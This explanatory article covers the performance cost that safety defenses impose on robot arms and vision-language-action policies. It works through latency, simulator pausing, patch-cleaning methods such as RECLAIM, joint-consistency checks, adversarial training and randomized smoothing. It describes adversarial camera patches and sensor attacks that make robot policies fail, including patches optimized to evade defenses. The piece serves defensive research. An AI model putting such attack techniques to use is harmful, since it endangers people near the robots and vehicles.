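# What safety defenses cost in precise robot control and autonomous driving

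## What a safety defense is and how its cost is measured

The software that controls robots and self-driving cars can fail in ways that hurt people or break things. An attacker may put a printed pattern in front of the camera, a learned controller may steer an arm into an obstacle, or a person may step into a machine's path. A safety defense is a component added to guard against such cases, for example by cleaning the camera image, correcting a command or stopping the machine. Most defenses run all the time, so a machine that has one may work more slowly, move less precisely or finish fewer tasks even when nothing threatens it, a loss called the safety tax.

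### The control loop and the models that run it

An automated machine reads its sensors, computes what to do, sends a command to its motors, and repeats. Each pass through this sense-decide-act loop is a control step, and an arm that runs at 20 steps a second has 50 milliseconds (ms) for each. Latency is the time from a sensor reading to the action based on it, and computing is only part of that time. In *When to Switch* (2026), a paper on how long a robot should follow one plan before making another, a real robot took 271 ms for each new plan: 122 ms to capture the camera image, 49 ms for the network, and 100 ms on the server that ran the model.

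Roboticists call the deciding part of the loop a policy. In much current research, the policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction ("put the bowl on the plate") into robot movements. These networks are large and slow. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) timed 19 model configurations on the Jetson AGX Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots, and found median prediction times from 77 ms to more than 6 seconds. The widely used model π0.5 took 405 ms, or about eight control steps.

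A model that slow cannot issue a new command every 50 ms, so it predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot executes before the model predicts again. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 with chunks of ten actions, and the robot executed five before switching to a new chunk. Five is a compromise. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) explains that executing many actions per chunk makes the robot slow to respond to new information, while executing few makes it jerk when a new chunk takes a different route from the last.

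Much of the evidence about such models comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks. In its Spatial suite, the arm puts a black bowl on a plate from varying arrangements. In the Object suite it puts grocery items in a basket, and in the Goal suite it does different things in one scene, such as opening a drawer. Most tasks in the Long suite combine two such jobs. *Reflex* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) lists four current policies with average success rates between 96.9% and 97.3%. When scores are this high, it is easy to notice if a defense lowers them. But the scores also overstate the policies' ability, because LIBERO's test scenes barely differ from its training scenes. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the benchmark measures memorization more than ability. A defense that doesn't lower LIBERO scores may still make a policy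 perform worse in a kitchen it hasn't memorized.

### Five kinds of defense

Input cleaning removes or paints over suspicious parts of a sensor image before the policy uses it. The benefit depends on removing the right pixels. In ordinary use, cleaning may also blur or delete something the robot needs.

A defense can smooth a policy's inputs or its outputs. Randomized smoothing runs the model on several noisy copies of the same input and combines the answers, which allows a provable bound on how far an attacker can shift the result. This requires more computation and gives the model noisier inputs than those it learned from. Output smoothing averages successive commands, which removes sudden jumps but also some of the quick movements a task may require.

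An action filter sits between the policy and the motors. In the usual formulation, which Li and colleagues set out, engineers define a set Ω of safe commands. When the policy proposes a command u, the filter sends the motors the closest safe command, which is the a in Ω that minimizes ‖a − u‖². If u is already safe, the filter changes nothing. Performance losses arise near the boundary of Ω. If engineers draw Ω too cautiously, the filter blocks harmless movements, and repeated corrections can push the arm into positions unlike any in the policy's training data, where the policy does worse.

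A runtime monitor runs alongside the control loop and raises an alarm when it detects or predicts failure. Some monitors compare the robot's path with successful demonstrations and respond within 100 ms. Others use a large vision-language model to inspect the scene, and Li and colleagues put the rate at about one check per second. The alarm has to be paired with a fallback, in which the machine slows down, stops, backs up, or asks a person for help.

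Real systems combine several of these defenses, and some are better supported than others. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety claims about robot manipulation into formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. Randomized smoothing and action filters can come with guarantees, but only against the disturbances and hazards the mathematics covers. The support for monitors and image cleaners comes mostly from test results. Two defenses with the same tax may therefore provide quite different levels of assurance.

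### What counts as the tax

The term comes from AI alignment. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* uses it broadly, counting developer time, extra computing and lost performance together. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, separates a performance tax (how much worse the finished system performs), a development tax (the effort of building the safer version) and a time-to-deployment tax (the delay before release). Here "safety tax" means only the first, the performance a system loses because of a defense in ordinary use, when no attack or hazard is present. For example, a company builds an action filter once, but the filter lengthens cycle times or causes failed tasks every day it runs. The tax can be negative, since a defense sometimes improves ordinary performance.

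The tax is measured separately from performance under attack. In an invented example, an arm completes 95 of 100 tasks without a defense and 92 with it when nobody is attacking, so the tax is three percentage points. If an attack then cuts the undefended arm to 10 and the defended arm to 80, the benefit is 70 percentage points. Papers often report instead the relative drop from clean to attacked performance, which for the defended arm is (92 − 80)/92, or 13%. That ratio can mislead because it ignores the tax. If a defense lowered clean success to 50 and kept it at 48 under attack, the drop would be only 4%, even though the arm would fail half its tasks when nobody was attacking.

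The most common measure of the tax is the change in clean success rate, the share of attempts in which the machine completes the task when nobody is attacking it. Measuring a small change takes many attempts. With 200 attempts and a true rate of 70%, chance alone can move the result by about six points in either direction, so a study of that size cannot establish a tax of two or three points. Success rate also doesn't measure speed, and an arm may complete every task but take twice as long. Studies therefore need to measure added latency (the extra delay inside the control loop) and added cycle time (the extra time for a whole job) separately.

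The false intervention rate is how often a defense acts when no action was needed. It is hard to interpret without a unit, because a small rate per check can add up to a high chance of false intervention over the many checks in a long task. A defense may also make the machine less precise or less strong. For example, a limit on contact force can leave a plug half-inserted. Measurements in millimetres and newtons capture this loss better than a success rate does, at least until the error is large enough to make the task fail.

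### Why delay turns into distance

Until a correction arrives, a moving machine continues on its old course. The distance it covers is its speed multiplied by the delay:

| Machine and speed | 50 ms | 200 ms | 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper at 5 cm/s | 2.5 mm | 10 mm | 5 cm |
| Car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 0.75 m | 3 m | 15 m |

The same arithmetic applies when the object moves while the robot waits. *The Speedup Paradox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models success on moving targets as a function of action quality and the product of delay and the rate at which the scene changes. If the scene does not change while the policy computes, that product is zero and the delay only makes the task take longer.

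Whether a 10 mm error matters depends on the task. An arm that drops packages into a wide basket can be off by 10 mm and still get them in. That error is too large for fitting parts with less than a millimetre of clearance, as on the motor production line described later. A controller that predicts motion can aim ahead to remove some of the error, but only to the extent that its prediction is accurate.

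The other remedy is to slow down. To keep the uncorrected distance within a tolerance, the machine must move no faster than the tolerance divided by the delay. With a tolerance of 1 mm and a delay of 200 ms, the limit is 5 mm/s, a tenth of the gripper's speed in the table. The last centimetre of an approach then takes 2 seconds instead of 0.2. Precision is unchanged, so someone who checked only the quality of the finished part would miss the slowdown.

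### Simulators that wait

Simulation can hide even the loss of task success that a slow defense causes. *RoboScope Kit* (2026), a system for running robot benchmarks, describes the standard routine: render an image, query the policy, advance the simulator using the returned action, and repeat until the task succeeds or the episode reaches a step limit. Simulated time passes only when the simulator advances. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, pauses its physics while the model computes and counts its deadlines in simulated time, so a slow reply uses up none of the time allowed. According to Chen and colleagues, most simulation benchmarks pause like this. In such a test, a defense that needed ten seconds per image would score the same as an otherwise identical one that needed ten milliseconds.

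*Homeward* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures a delay that pausing the simulator had hidden in its own results. When a robot's camera has been bumped or moved, the method redraws each image from the original viewpoint. It is meant more for accidents than for attacks, but it runs at the same point in the control loop as input cleaning and also adds delay, about 0.21 seconds per query on a data-center processor. With a policy that executes eight 50 ms actions per chunk, the robot stands still for an extra 210 ms for every 400 ms of movement.

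They then imposed a delay of 0.25 seconds per query in two ways. When the robot held still and waited, success on the Goal and Long suites changed by between −3.7 and +1.2 percentage points. When the robot kept moving and acted on images 0.25 seconds old, success with the correction fell by 38 to 70 points, because each new chunk began from a position the arm had already left and repeated movements it had already made. Waiting is therefore the safe choice in a still scene, although it makes the task take longer.

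A robot's success rate may not reflect how long it spends waiting for predictions, even in tests that run in real time. *vla.cpp* (2026) tested software that runs VLA models on different hardware. The robot succeeded in 12 to 15 out of 20 attempts, while the share of time it spent waiting for a prediction rose from 8% to 73%.

### How much success a delay costs

Wen and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of how delay affects manipulation. They modified four LIBERO tasks so that the target moved. The arm had to drop a package into a moving basket, set a bowl on a moving plate, pick a bowl off a moving cabinet, or open a drawer in that cabinet. They tested three VLA policies, all close to perfect on the original still scenes, at target speeds from 1 mm/s to 20 cm/s. They inserted delays of 0 to 250 ms, in steps of 50 ms, and kept the simulation running during each delay. They ran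 200 attempts for each condition.

When targets barely moved, a 200 ms delay changed π0.5's success rate by only a few percentage points on any task. When they moved at 10 cm/s, a 100 ms delay cut success at setting the bowl on the plate from 71.5% to 40.5%, but success at picking up the moving bowl fell only from 86.5% to 74.0%. The tasks differ partly because they allow different amounts of error. The bowl must land within 3 cm of the plate's center, and the plate travels 2 cm in 200 ms. The basket allows more error because it is 12.2 cm wide.

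In these runs the arm stopped during each computation, which was itself a source of failure. At a delay of 200 ms, the stops lowered the arm's average approach speed toward the basket by 34%, so it fell behind. With the same delay and the target moving at 10 cm/s, π0.5's success at the basket task rose from 48.5% to 81.5% when the arm kept executing its earlier chunk of actions while the model computed the next. The same change did not reliably fix the bowl-on-plate task, where the outdated image was also a problem.

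Wen and colleagues fit a simple rule to these results, in which a delay has the same effect as a faster target. Success at target speed v with a delay is roughly the success at speed λv without one, where λ grows with the age of the images and the share of time the arm stands idle. For π0.5 setting down the bowl, the fitted λ is about 1.46 for a 100 ms delay with pauses, so a plate moving at 10 cm/s becomes about as hard to hit as one moving at 14.6 cm/s without a delay. The rule predicted π0.5's success at delays left out of the fit with a typical error of 5.7 points.

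The delays in this study represent slow policies, and none of the runs included a defense. But a cleaning step or filter that runs before each action adds to the same delay, and the arm cannot make up for a delay, whatever its source. Two features of the design affect how the results apply to defenses. The comparison starts from zero delay, whereas a real robot already has some before a defense is added. The experimenters also extended each deadline by the time the arm spent waiting, so the figures include the drop in success but not the added time.

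Tests on physical robots show the same pattern, though with much smaller samples. Wen and colleagues had a small tabletop arm pick up a bag moving at 2 cm/s. Success fell from three attempts in five to none as the delay rose from 267 to 467 ms, while the arm never failed with still targets. *RealtimeWAM* (2026) sped up two robot policies and tested them on five real tasks. Cutting the delay from 211 to 24 ms raised average success from 35.6% to 52.8% for one policy, and cutting it from 641 to 65 ms raised average success from 33.6% to 70.8% for the other. Success at getting a rolling can into a bowl rose from 10% to 46% with the first policy and from 0% to 32% with the second, but success at hanging up a mug hardly changed with either.

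## Cleaning a robot's camera images to remove adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a pattern, printed or inserted into the camera image, that makes a vision model act wrongly. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used patches of only 50 by 50 pixels. Its main patch cut the success rate of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA model common in this research, from 69% to zero on LIBERO.

### Filtering the whole image

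The simplest defense runs every image through the same filter to try to destroy the fine detail a patch depends on. JPEG compression discards detail, blur averages neighboring pixels, and bit-depth reduction cuts the number of shades of each color. These filters take little computation and don't require locating the patch.

Simple image filters, such as JPEG compression and blur, rarely stop an attack. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that their patch made OpenVLA fail in 81.0% of episodes with no filter, 79.2% with JPEG compression and 80.2% with blur. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested compression at quality 10 on JPEG's 100-point scale, and the attack still succeeded in 90% of OpenVLA's episodes. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*,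 a different group, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), had already tried JPEG compression, median blur, bit-depth reduction and added noise, and their patches got past most of them.

In *DRIFT* (2026), JPEG compression at quality 50 cut one attack's success rate to 2%. When the attacker accounted for compression while optimizing the patch, the rate rose to 28.7%, still much lower than on unfiltered images.

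These experiments provide little evidence about how much cleaning the images lowers a robot's success when there is no attack. In *DRIFT*, success without an attack stayed between 71% and 100% across all suites and compression levels, which rules out a collapse but is too wide a range to reveal a loss of a few points. *Learned Image Compression for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies compression rather than defense, suggests that LIBERO tasks tolerate heavy compression. In most of its tests on a harder version of LIBERO, success came close to the uncompressed level at 0.03 to 0.05 bits per pixel, compared with 24 for a raw color image. But its compressors were neural networks, which keep more useful detail than JPEG at such sizes.

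How much a filter hurts performance also depends on the size of the objects the robot must see. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on controllers that use a learned model of their surroundings, found that a plate and a table remain recognizable after JPEG compression or median filtering, but the same filters can blur the thin pole that a controller must balance on a cart. LIBERO's bowls and baskets are therefore a favorable case, and a filter that doesn't hurt performance there might still hide a wire or the edge of a connector.

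### How RECLAIM chooses what to edit

RECLAIM edits only the part of the image that seems to be misleading the policy. It finds that part using the policy's attention weights, which show how strongly the network draws on each area of the image. It needs no retraining or second network.

A patch tends to hold attention for many steps in a row, so RECLAIM searches for regions with steady attention. For each cell of a grid laid over the image, it divides the running mean of attention by the running standard deviation, which gives steady attention a higher score than flickering attention. The robot's own arm and gripper also legitimately draw steady attention, so RECLAIM lowers the scores of the cells they occupy. It uses the joint angles and the camera's position to compute where they appear in the image, then multiplies each cell's score by e^(−G). G runs from 0 for a cell clear of the robot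 to 1 for a cell the robot fills, which keeps 37% of its score. Up to five of the highest-scoring regions become candidates.

RECLAIM then tries edits on each region. Its nine edits include blending the region with gray, blurring it, filling it with surrounding colors, and inpainting, which reconstructs the region from its edges. RECLAIM runs the policy on the edited images and compares the results with those for the original. An edit qualifies only if the region originally drew enough attention and the edit reduces that attention by a minimum fraction. A different kind of edit to the same region must also leave attention over the rest of the scene about the same, which screens out effects that depend on one way of altering the region.

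Each qualifying edit gets a score:

J = r + 0.3 × ΔH / (s + |ΔH|)

Here r is the fraction by which the edit reduces attention on the region, ΔH is the drop in the policy's uncertainty about its next action, and s is a scale measured on normal images. The second term cannot exceed 0.3, so the reduction in attention usually determines which edit scores higher. The defense uses the highest-scoring edit if it passes some final checks. If no edit qualifies, the policy gets the original image.

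RECLAIM runs this full search once every 20 control steps and keeps applying the chosen edit in between. If the arm moves into the edited region or the policy stops producing valid actions, RECLAIM drops the edit and passes the original image to the policy until the next search. Each search considers new candidates and up to three edits from the previous 120 steps.

The method works much better when it compares edits and keeps results from one step to the next. Under attack, the complete method succeeded in 52.9% of attempts. Success fell to 7.1% when Zhu and colleagues grayed out all the suspicious regions without comparing edits, and to 4.2% when they repeated the search at every step and kept nothing between steps.

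The procedure does not directly check whether a region matters to the task. A bowl that draws steady attention can become a candidate for removal just as a patch can, and only the indirect tests can keep it in the image.

### What RECLAIM recovers and what it costs

The table shows OpenVLA's success rates in percent. The gray patch is a plain square, and the shuffled patch is the adversarial patch with its pixels in random order. Both have the same size and positions as the adversarial patch, but neither is an attack.

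| What the camera sees | All suites, no defense | All suites, RECLAIM | Long, no defense | Long, RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.8 | 67.5 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Gray patch | 67.9 | 59.2 | 53.3 | 28.3 |
| Shuffled patch | 69.6 | 61.3 | 43.3 | 18.3 |
| Adversarial patch | 0.0 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 38.3 |

RECLAIM restored about three-quarters of the success that the main attack had removed. Against three other kinds of patch, it raised the success rate from less than 9% to between 38% and 55%. It helped a second policy, NORA, much less, raising its success rate under attack from 37.1% to 40.1%. All these tests used ready-made patches, so the results don't cover an attacker who designs a patch to defeat RECLAIM.

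With no patch in view, 55 of 80 attempts succeeded without the defense (68.75%) and 54 with it (67.5%), so the overall loss looks negligible. That average combines gains on Object and Goal with a loss on Long, where success fell from 50% to 30%. Long had about 20 attempts in each condition, so the fall amounts to four attempts and could easily be due to chance.

The harmless patches give stronger evidence. They barely changed the undefended policy's overall success, but with RECLAIM running, success on Long fell by 25 points with either one. Each figure comes from 60 attempts that reuse 20 starting arrangements with three patch positions, so they carry less information than 60 independent attempts would. Even so, a fall of that size in both conditions is unlikely to be due to chance. Real workspaces contain labels, stickers and posters, so the overall losses of 8.3 and 8.8 points are a better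 estimate of how much RECLAIM would reduce a robot's success there than the 1.25 points measured in bare scenes.

Averaged over all steps, the overlap between the area RECLAIM edited and the patch was about 1% for harmless patches, compared with 51% for the adversarial patch. The edits that made the robot fail tasks must therefore have fallen mostly on other parts of the scene. This may also explain why, in the table, the defended policy did better on Long with an adversarial patch in view than with none. An adversarial patch dominates the policy's attention and gives the search a clear target. Without one, the search may select something the task needs.

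Zhu and colleagues suggest that performance drops most on Long because small errors build up over its longer sequences. The number of searches probably contributes too. An episode on Long can last 520 steps and include 26 searches, compared with 11 searches on Spatial, and each search is another chance to pick a bad edit. Success also fell on Spatial, from 80% to 58% with the gray patch in view, but a 15-point rise on Goal offset much of this drop in the average.

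### Pauses of six seconds

RECLAIM is slow, though much faster than PAD and APEX, the two older methods that Zhu and colleagues compared it with. Researchers developed both for image recognition, where nothing moves while the computer works. PAD looks for areas that stand out statistically from their surroundings, traces their outlines with a separate segmentation network and blacks them out. APEX also uses a segmentation network to find the patch, and a second network to fill in a plausible background. The times below are averages on an RTX 4090 graphics card, and the third column multiplies them by 300 steps, the limit for a task in the Goal suite.

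| Defense | Time per control step | Computing time for 300 steps | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 265 ms | 1.3 minutes | 0% |
| RECLAIM | 549 ms | 2.7 minutes | 52.9% |
| PAD | 2.4 s | 12 minutes | 40.8% |
| APEX | 6.3 s | 31 minutes | 47.5% (Object and Goal only) |

On the two suites where APEX ran, RECLAIM reached 67.5%. The PAD figure is for a version that Zhu and colleagues sped up, and they estimate the original would need 10.6 seconds per step. They tested PAD and APEX only with the adversarial patch in view, so these experiments don't show whether either preserves clean success better than RECLAIM.

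RECLAIM averages 549 ms per step. An ordinary step takes 263 ms, about the same as with no defense, but a full search takes 5.9 seconds because the policy has to run on many edited images. A real arm that waited for each search would move for about five seconds, stop for almost six, and repeat this until the task was done. The success rates don't reflect these delays because the simulator pauses while the software computes.

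In a still scene, the freezes would roughly double the time a task takes. They would do more harm when objects are moving, since a part on a conveyor at 5 cm/s travels 29 cm during one search. The search could instead run on a second processor while the arm keeps moving, but the chosen edit would then be based on the scene as it was about six seconds earlier.

A newer policy that predicts action chunks would need fewer computations for the same amount of movement. But RECLAIM doesn't transfer directly to all such policies, because its measure of uncertainty needs the probabilities that OpenVLA assigns to a fixed list of possible actions. Models such as π0, the predecessor of π0.5, generate continuous movements and have no such list.

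### Checking the image against the joints

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a defense that edits the image only after an alarm. The alarm relies on the robot's joint sensors, which a patch cannot alter. Wang, Xu and Li noticed that patches able to disrupt many tasks distort how the model represents the robot. Some create features that resemble a second arm, and others suppress the features of the real one.

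The defense first computes where the wrist and gripper should appear in the image, using the joint angles, the robot's dimensions and the camera's calibration. It then estimates where the model locates the robot, by comparing the visual features in each image cell with stored statistics for robot and background. The alarm depends on the distance between the two:

D = √(Σ πₖdₖ²)

In this formula, πₖ is cell k's share of the robot-like evidence, and dₖ is its distance from the nearest cell where the robot should be. When the two estimates agree, D is close to zero and the image goes to the policy unchanged. When D exceeds a threshold, the defense hides the cells that contribute most to the mismatch from the network, one at a time, until D falls below the threshold or the number of hidden cells reaches a limit. It never hides the cells where the robot should be.

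The defense lowers success on clean images only slightly because it leaves most of them unchanged. Across four LIBERO suites and two policies, clean success stayed within three points of the undefended rate in every case, averaging 79.9% with the defense and 80.0% without it. The defense could still lower success on individual suites by a few points, which tests of this size would miss. There was no sign of the large loss that RECLAIM caused on the Long suite, where OpenVLA scored 55% with this defense and 53% without it.

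This is reassuring because false alarms must have been fairly common. The detector flagged 2.3% of OpenVLA's clean images on Long, or about 12 in a 520-step episode. Briefly hiding a few cells apparently does little harm.

Recovery was also good. Against the type of attack that Zhu and colleagues used as their main test, OpenVLA's success rate rose from zero to between 45% and 75%, depending on the suite. RECLAIM's range was 38% to 70%, but the comparison is rough because the two teams used different patches and starting positions.

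Unlike RECLAIM, this defense has run on a physical robot. A WidowX arm had to pick up a yellow duck and put it in a blue bowl. Without the defense, it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with no patch and in 5 of 20 with one. With the defense on, the detector found the patch in all 20 attacked trials and the arm succeeded in 16. Wang, Xu and Li report no trials of the defended arm without a patch, so the defense's effect on the physical robot's normal performance is unknown.

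The delay is also unknown, because the method's developers give no timings. They call it lightweight in contrast to CertVLA, a certified defense that must run the policy several times per decision. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists defense latency among the things that strong studies of such attacks should report. The routine check probably takes little computation, because it uses features from the policy's own vision network. An alarm takes more, because it triggers gradient calculations on 16 noisy copies of the image and then another pass through the vision network for every cell hidden. An arm might therefore run at nearly full speed most of the time but pause at each alarm, including false ones.

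The alarm's main gap is that it misses a patch that makes the model misjudge the position of the bowl but leaves its picture of the robot intact, because such a patch produces no mismatch. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge this and argue that such a patch would require detailed knowledge of the task. They also tested patches optimized to keep D low. These lost most of their effect, but they tested them only against OpenVLA on the Spatial suite.

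The alarm can also go off when there is no attack. If something knocks the camera a few degrees out of place, the robot's expected and perceived positions no longer match. The warning is useful in that case, but hiding parts of the image doesn't restore the viewpoint. In one attack, the experimenters added a picture of a second robot arm to the scene, and the detector usually flagged it. A real second arm at the same workstation would look much the same, so it might also set off the alarm unless the defense had that arm's joint readings too.

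### Training the policy to resist

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the policy's training data so that the policy learns to act correctly despite them. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) is a method of this kind that corrects where the policy directs its attention. It adds no computing time during operation because the robot runs the same network as before, so any downside has to appear in the quality of the robot's behavior.

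Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, retrained four policies with 30% attacked data. Their attacks interfere with the camera itself, using lasers, projected light, electromagnetic signals and ultrasound, so the results may not carry over to patches. Before retraining, OpenVLA failed almost every task under medium-strength ultrasound blur. Afterward, it succeeded in 57% of attempts on Spatial tasks and 67% on Object tasks, but only 8% on Long tasks. Retraining helped little against projected light.

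In Lu and colleagues' table, clean success falls by an average of 1.4 percentage points over the 16 combinations of policy and suite, although they report an average loss of about 3%. The loss of about 3 points applies to OpenVLA alone. The largest single loss was again on Long, where π0 fell from 85.2% to 77.4%, while another policy gained slightly there.

In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of training on images attacked with patches and found no clear drop in success on clean images. Clean success on Long was between 90.0% and 93.3%, compared with 93.3% before training, and on Goal it rose slightly. They measured each rate over only 30 episodes per training run, so they could have missed a drop of a few points.

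A model can also lose an ability without its clean success rate falling, if the test tasks don't require that ability. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) describes VLA models that became robust to changes in lighting but blind to color. A robot running such a model could still put the only bowl on the table onto a plate, but would fail if asked for the red bowl when there were two.

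### When the defense acts late

Cleaning a robot's images doesn't undo the movements a patch has already caused. Wu and colleagues measured this effect with OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts chunks of eight actions at 20 actions a second. They let a patch act for a set number of chunks, removed it completely, and let the policy finish the task within the original step limit. This is equivalent to cleaning the images perfectly but starting late.

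Without any disturbance, the policy completed every episode tested. One chunk after the patch first took effect, the policy could still complete 70.7% of episodes on Long and 93.5% on Goal. After five chunks, or two seconds of movement, it could complete 36.2% on Long and 39.3% on Goal. Errors of the same size in a constant random direction did far less damage, leaving 87.0% of episodes on Long recoverable after five chunks, so the patch had steered the arm into especially unfavorable positions. No object left the workspace and every failure came from running out of steps, so a longer time limit might have saved some of the episodes.

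Real defenses are imperfect, and for them lateness is just as costly. Wu and colleagues also left the patch in view and switched to an adversarially trained policy partway through:

| Suite | No defense | Switch after one chunk | Switch after five chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 7.7% | 47.4% | 20.5% |
| Goal | 21.4% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

Each percentage is based on fewer than 30 episodes per training run, but the decline was similar for all three training methods and much larger than the differences between them.

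If a patch comes into view just after RECLAIM searches for one, it can steer the arm for up to 20 steps, or two and a half of these chunks, before the next search. Searching more often doesn't easily fix this, since the variant that searched at every step failed. The consistency check runs on each new image, so it could respond sooner if hiding the cells is quick.

Computing time makes the defense later only if the arm keeps moving during the computation. At 20 actions a second, the arm would make five more chunks of misdirected movement in two seconds, and PAD takes longer than that to process a single image.

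## Smoothing inputs and commands

Image cleaning has to find a disturbance before it can remove it. Without locating the disturbance, randomized smoothing adds noise to the whole input, which makes a provable guarantee possible. Smoothing the robot's commands is simpler, but it provides almost no guarantees and still reduces performance somewhat.

### From classifiers to controllers

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, set out the standard result for an image classifier. The smoothed classifier runs the original one on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If that label wins with probability p, where p is above one half, then no change to the image smaller than R can alter the answer:

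R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90%, 2.33 for 99%). R measures the total change to the image as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The result holds because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies too little to change many votes.

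More noise increases R only if the classifier can still recognize the noisy inputs. With σ = 0.1 and 99% of the vote, R is 0.23. If doubling σ cuts the vote to 85%, R falls to 0.21, so both the classifier and its guarantee get worse.

Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the defender estimates it by running the model many times. Seferis and colleagues put the usual requirement at 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per input, and their own analysis reduces it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. At the 265 ms per step that OpenVLA took in the RECLAIM tests, running 10,000 copies one after another would take 44 minutes, and even 100 would take 26 seconds. Voting also requires a fixed list of options, such as "base-forward" and "gripper-close". An arm that moves continuously has no such list, and two noisy copies would almost never produce exactly the same movement.

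### Certifying a reward or an action

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the vote. At each step t, their smoothed policy adds fresh noise to its observation o and acts on that single noisy reading:

π̄(· | oₜ) = π(· | oₜ + δₜ), with δₜ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

This takes one model run per step, the same as with no defense. The guarantee applies to the total reward of an episode, and individual actions may change under attack. If the smoothed policy succeeds with probability p when nobody is attacking, then under attack it succeeds with probability at least

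Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where B is the combined size of all the attacker's changes over the episode. The attacker may watch the robot and adapt. That possibility required a new proof, because an adaptive attacker's later changes can depend on the earlier noise, which breaks the standard argument.

Under this formula, more noise strengthens the guarantee only if the policy's clean success rate doesn't fall too far. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time with no attack, and B equals σ, the guaranteed success rate is 74%. Doubling σ raises it to 87%, provided the policy still succeeds 95% of the time in the heavier noise. If clean success drops to 87%, the guarantee falls back to about 74%, and the robot fails more often in ordinary use without a stronger guarantee.

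Estimating a guarantee before deployment is the most time-consuming step. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each one. That is manageable in a simulator, but a physical arm that needs a minute per attempt would have to run nonstop for about a week.

They tested the method on two simple control problems and two Atari games, and added noise during training as well. For balancing a pole on a cart and for a single point of Pong, the method guaranteed more reward against any attacker within the budget than undefended agents earned under an actual attack. For a full game of Pong, played to 21 points, the guarantee was useless. The formula assumes that one disturbance can spoil everything that follows. Also, the budget needed to attack a whole game grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the policy's tolerance for noise stays the same. Long robot tasks would have this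 problem too, because an attacker who makes an equal change to each of 300 images uses a total budget about 17 times the size of one change.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify single actions as well as rewards. Their method applies to policies that give each available action a value and choose the highest. It averages the values over many noisy copies of the observation, then computes how large a change the chosen action can withstand:

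r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

The terms q₁ and q₂ are the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. σ multiplies the bracket, but raising it also brings the two values closer together, so the guarantee shrinks beyond some noise level. Unlike Kumar and colleagues' version, the defense needs many model runs at every step while the robot is working. A chain of these guarantees protects the final reward only if every step has one.

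All these guarantees are based on how well the policy performs in noise. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) found that early smoothed policies often earned very low rewards even without an attack, and developed training methods that raised rewards both with and without one.

### A guarantee for a controller that nobody runs

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) measured how much smoothing reduces performance in a small simulated warehouse. Four robots share an 8-by-8 grid, and each has 64 steps to reach its own goal. A robot sees only the 5-by-5 window around it, encoded as 75 zeros and ones that mark obstacles, other robots and the direction of the goal. At each step it waits or moves one cell. All four robots run the same network, and a robot that turns the wrong way can block the others.

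Ahmed trained the network in several ways and tested each version without smoothing against 21 disturbances, from random sensor noise to deliberate attacks. Success is the share of robots that reach their goals.

| Training | Clean success | Success under the worst disturbance | Average certified radius if smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| With attacked observations | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
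| The same, plus a term favoring stability under noise | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| With attacked observations, then separate retraining for stability | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The last column is for a different controller from the other two, in which Ahmed put each policy in a wrapper that adds noise with σ = 0.10 and takes a vote. The wrapper cut clean success to about 65%, a drop of roughly 30 points for the better policies. Ahmed judged this impractical and chose the unsmoothed model for deployment.

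That choice gives up the guarantee, because the proof applies to a vote among noisy copies, while the deployed policy makes one decision from one reading. A change much smaller than the certified radius might flip that decision. Ahmed acknowledges this and uses the radius only to compare training methods.

Even with the wrapper on, the guarantee would have covered only small changes. A single phantom obstacle changes one of the 75 numbers from 0 to 1, a change seven times the certified radius of 0.141. An attack that shifts every number by 0.2, as some of Ahmed's did, can reach a size of 1.7. With σ = 0.10 and the 500 noisy copies Ahmed used, the radius cannot exceed about 0.22 even if every vote agrees. Covering one phantom obstacle would take more than four times as much noise, and the current amount already stops a third of the robots from reaching their goals.

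The radius is also a poor guide to which policy is better. The policy in the last row has the largest radius and the worst results, both with and without an attack. A policy that always waited would have the largest radius possible, since noise would never change its output.

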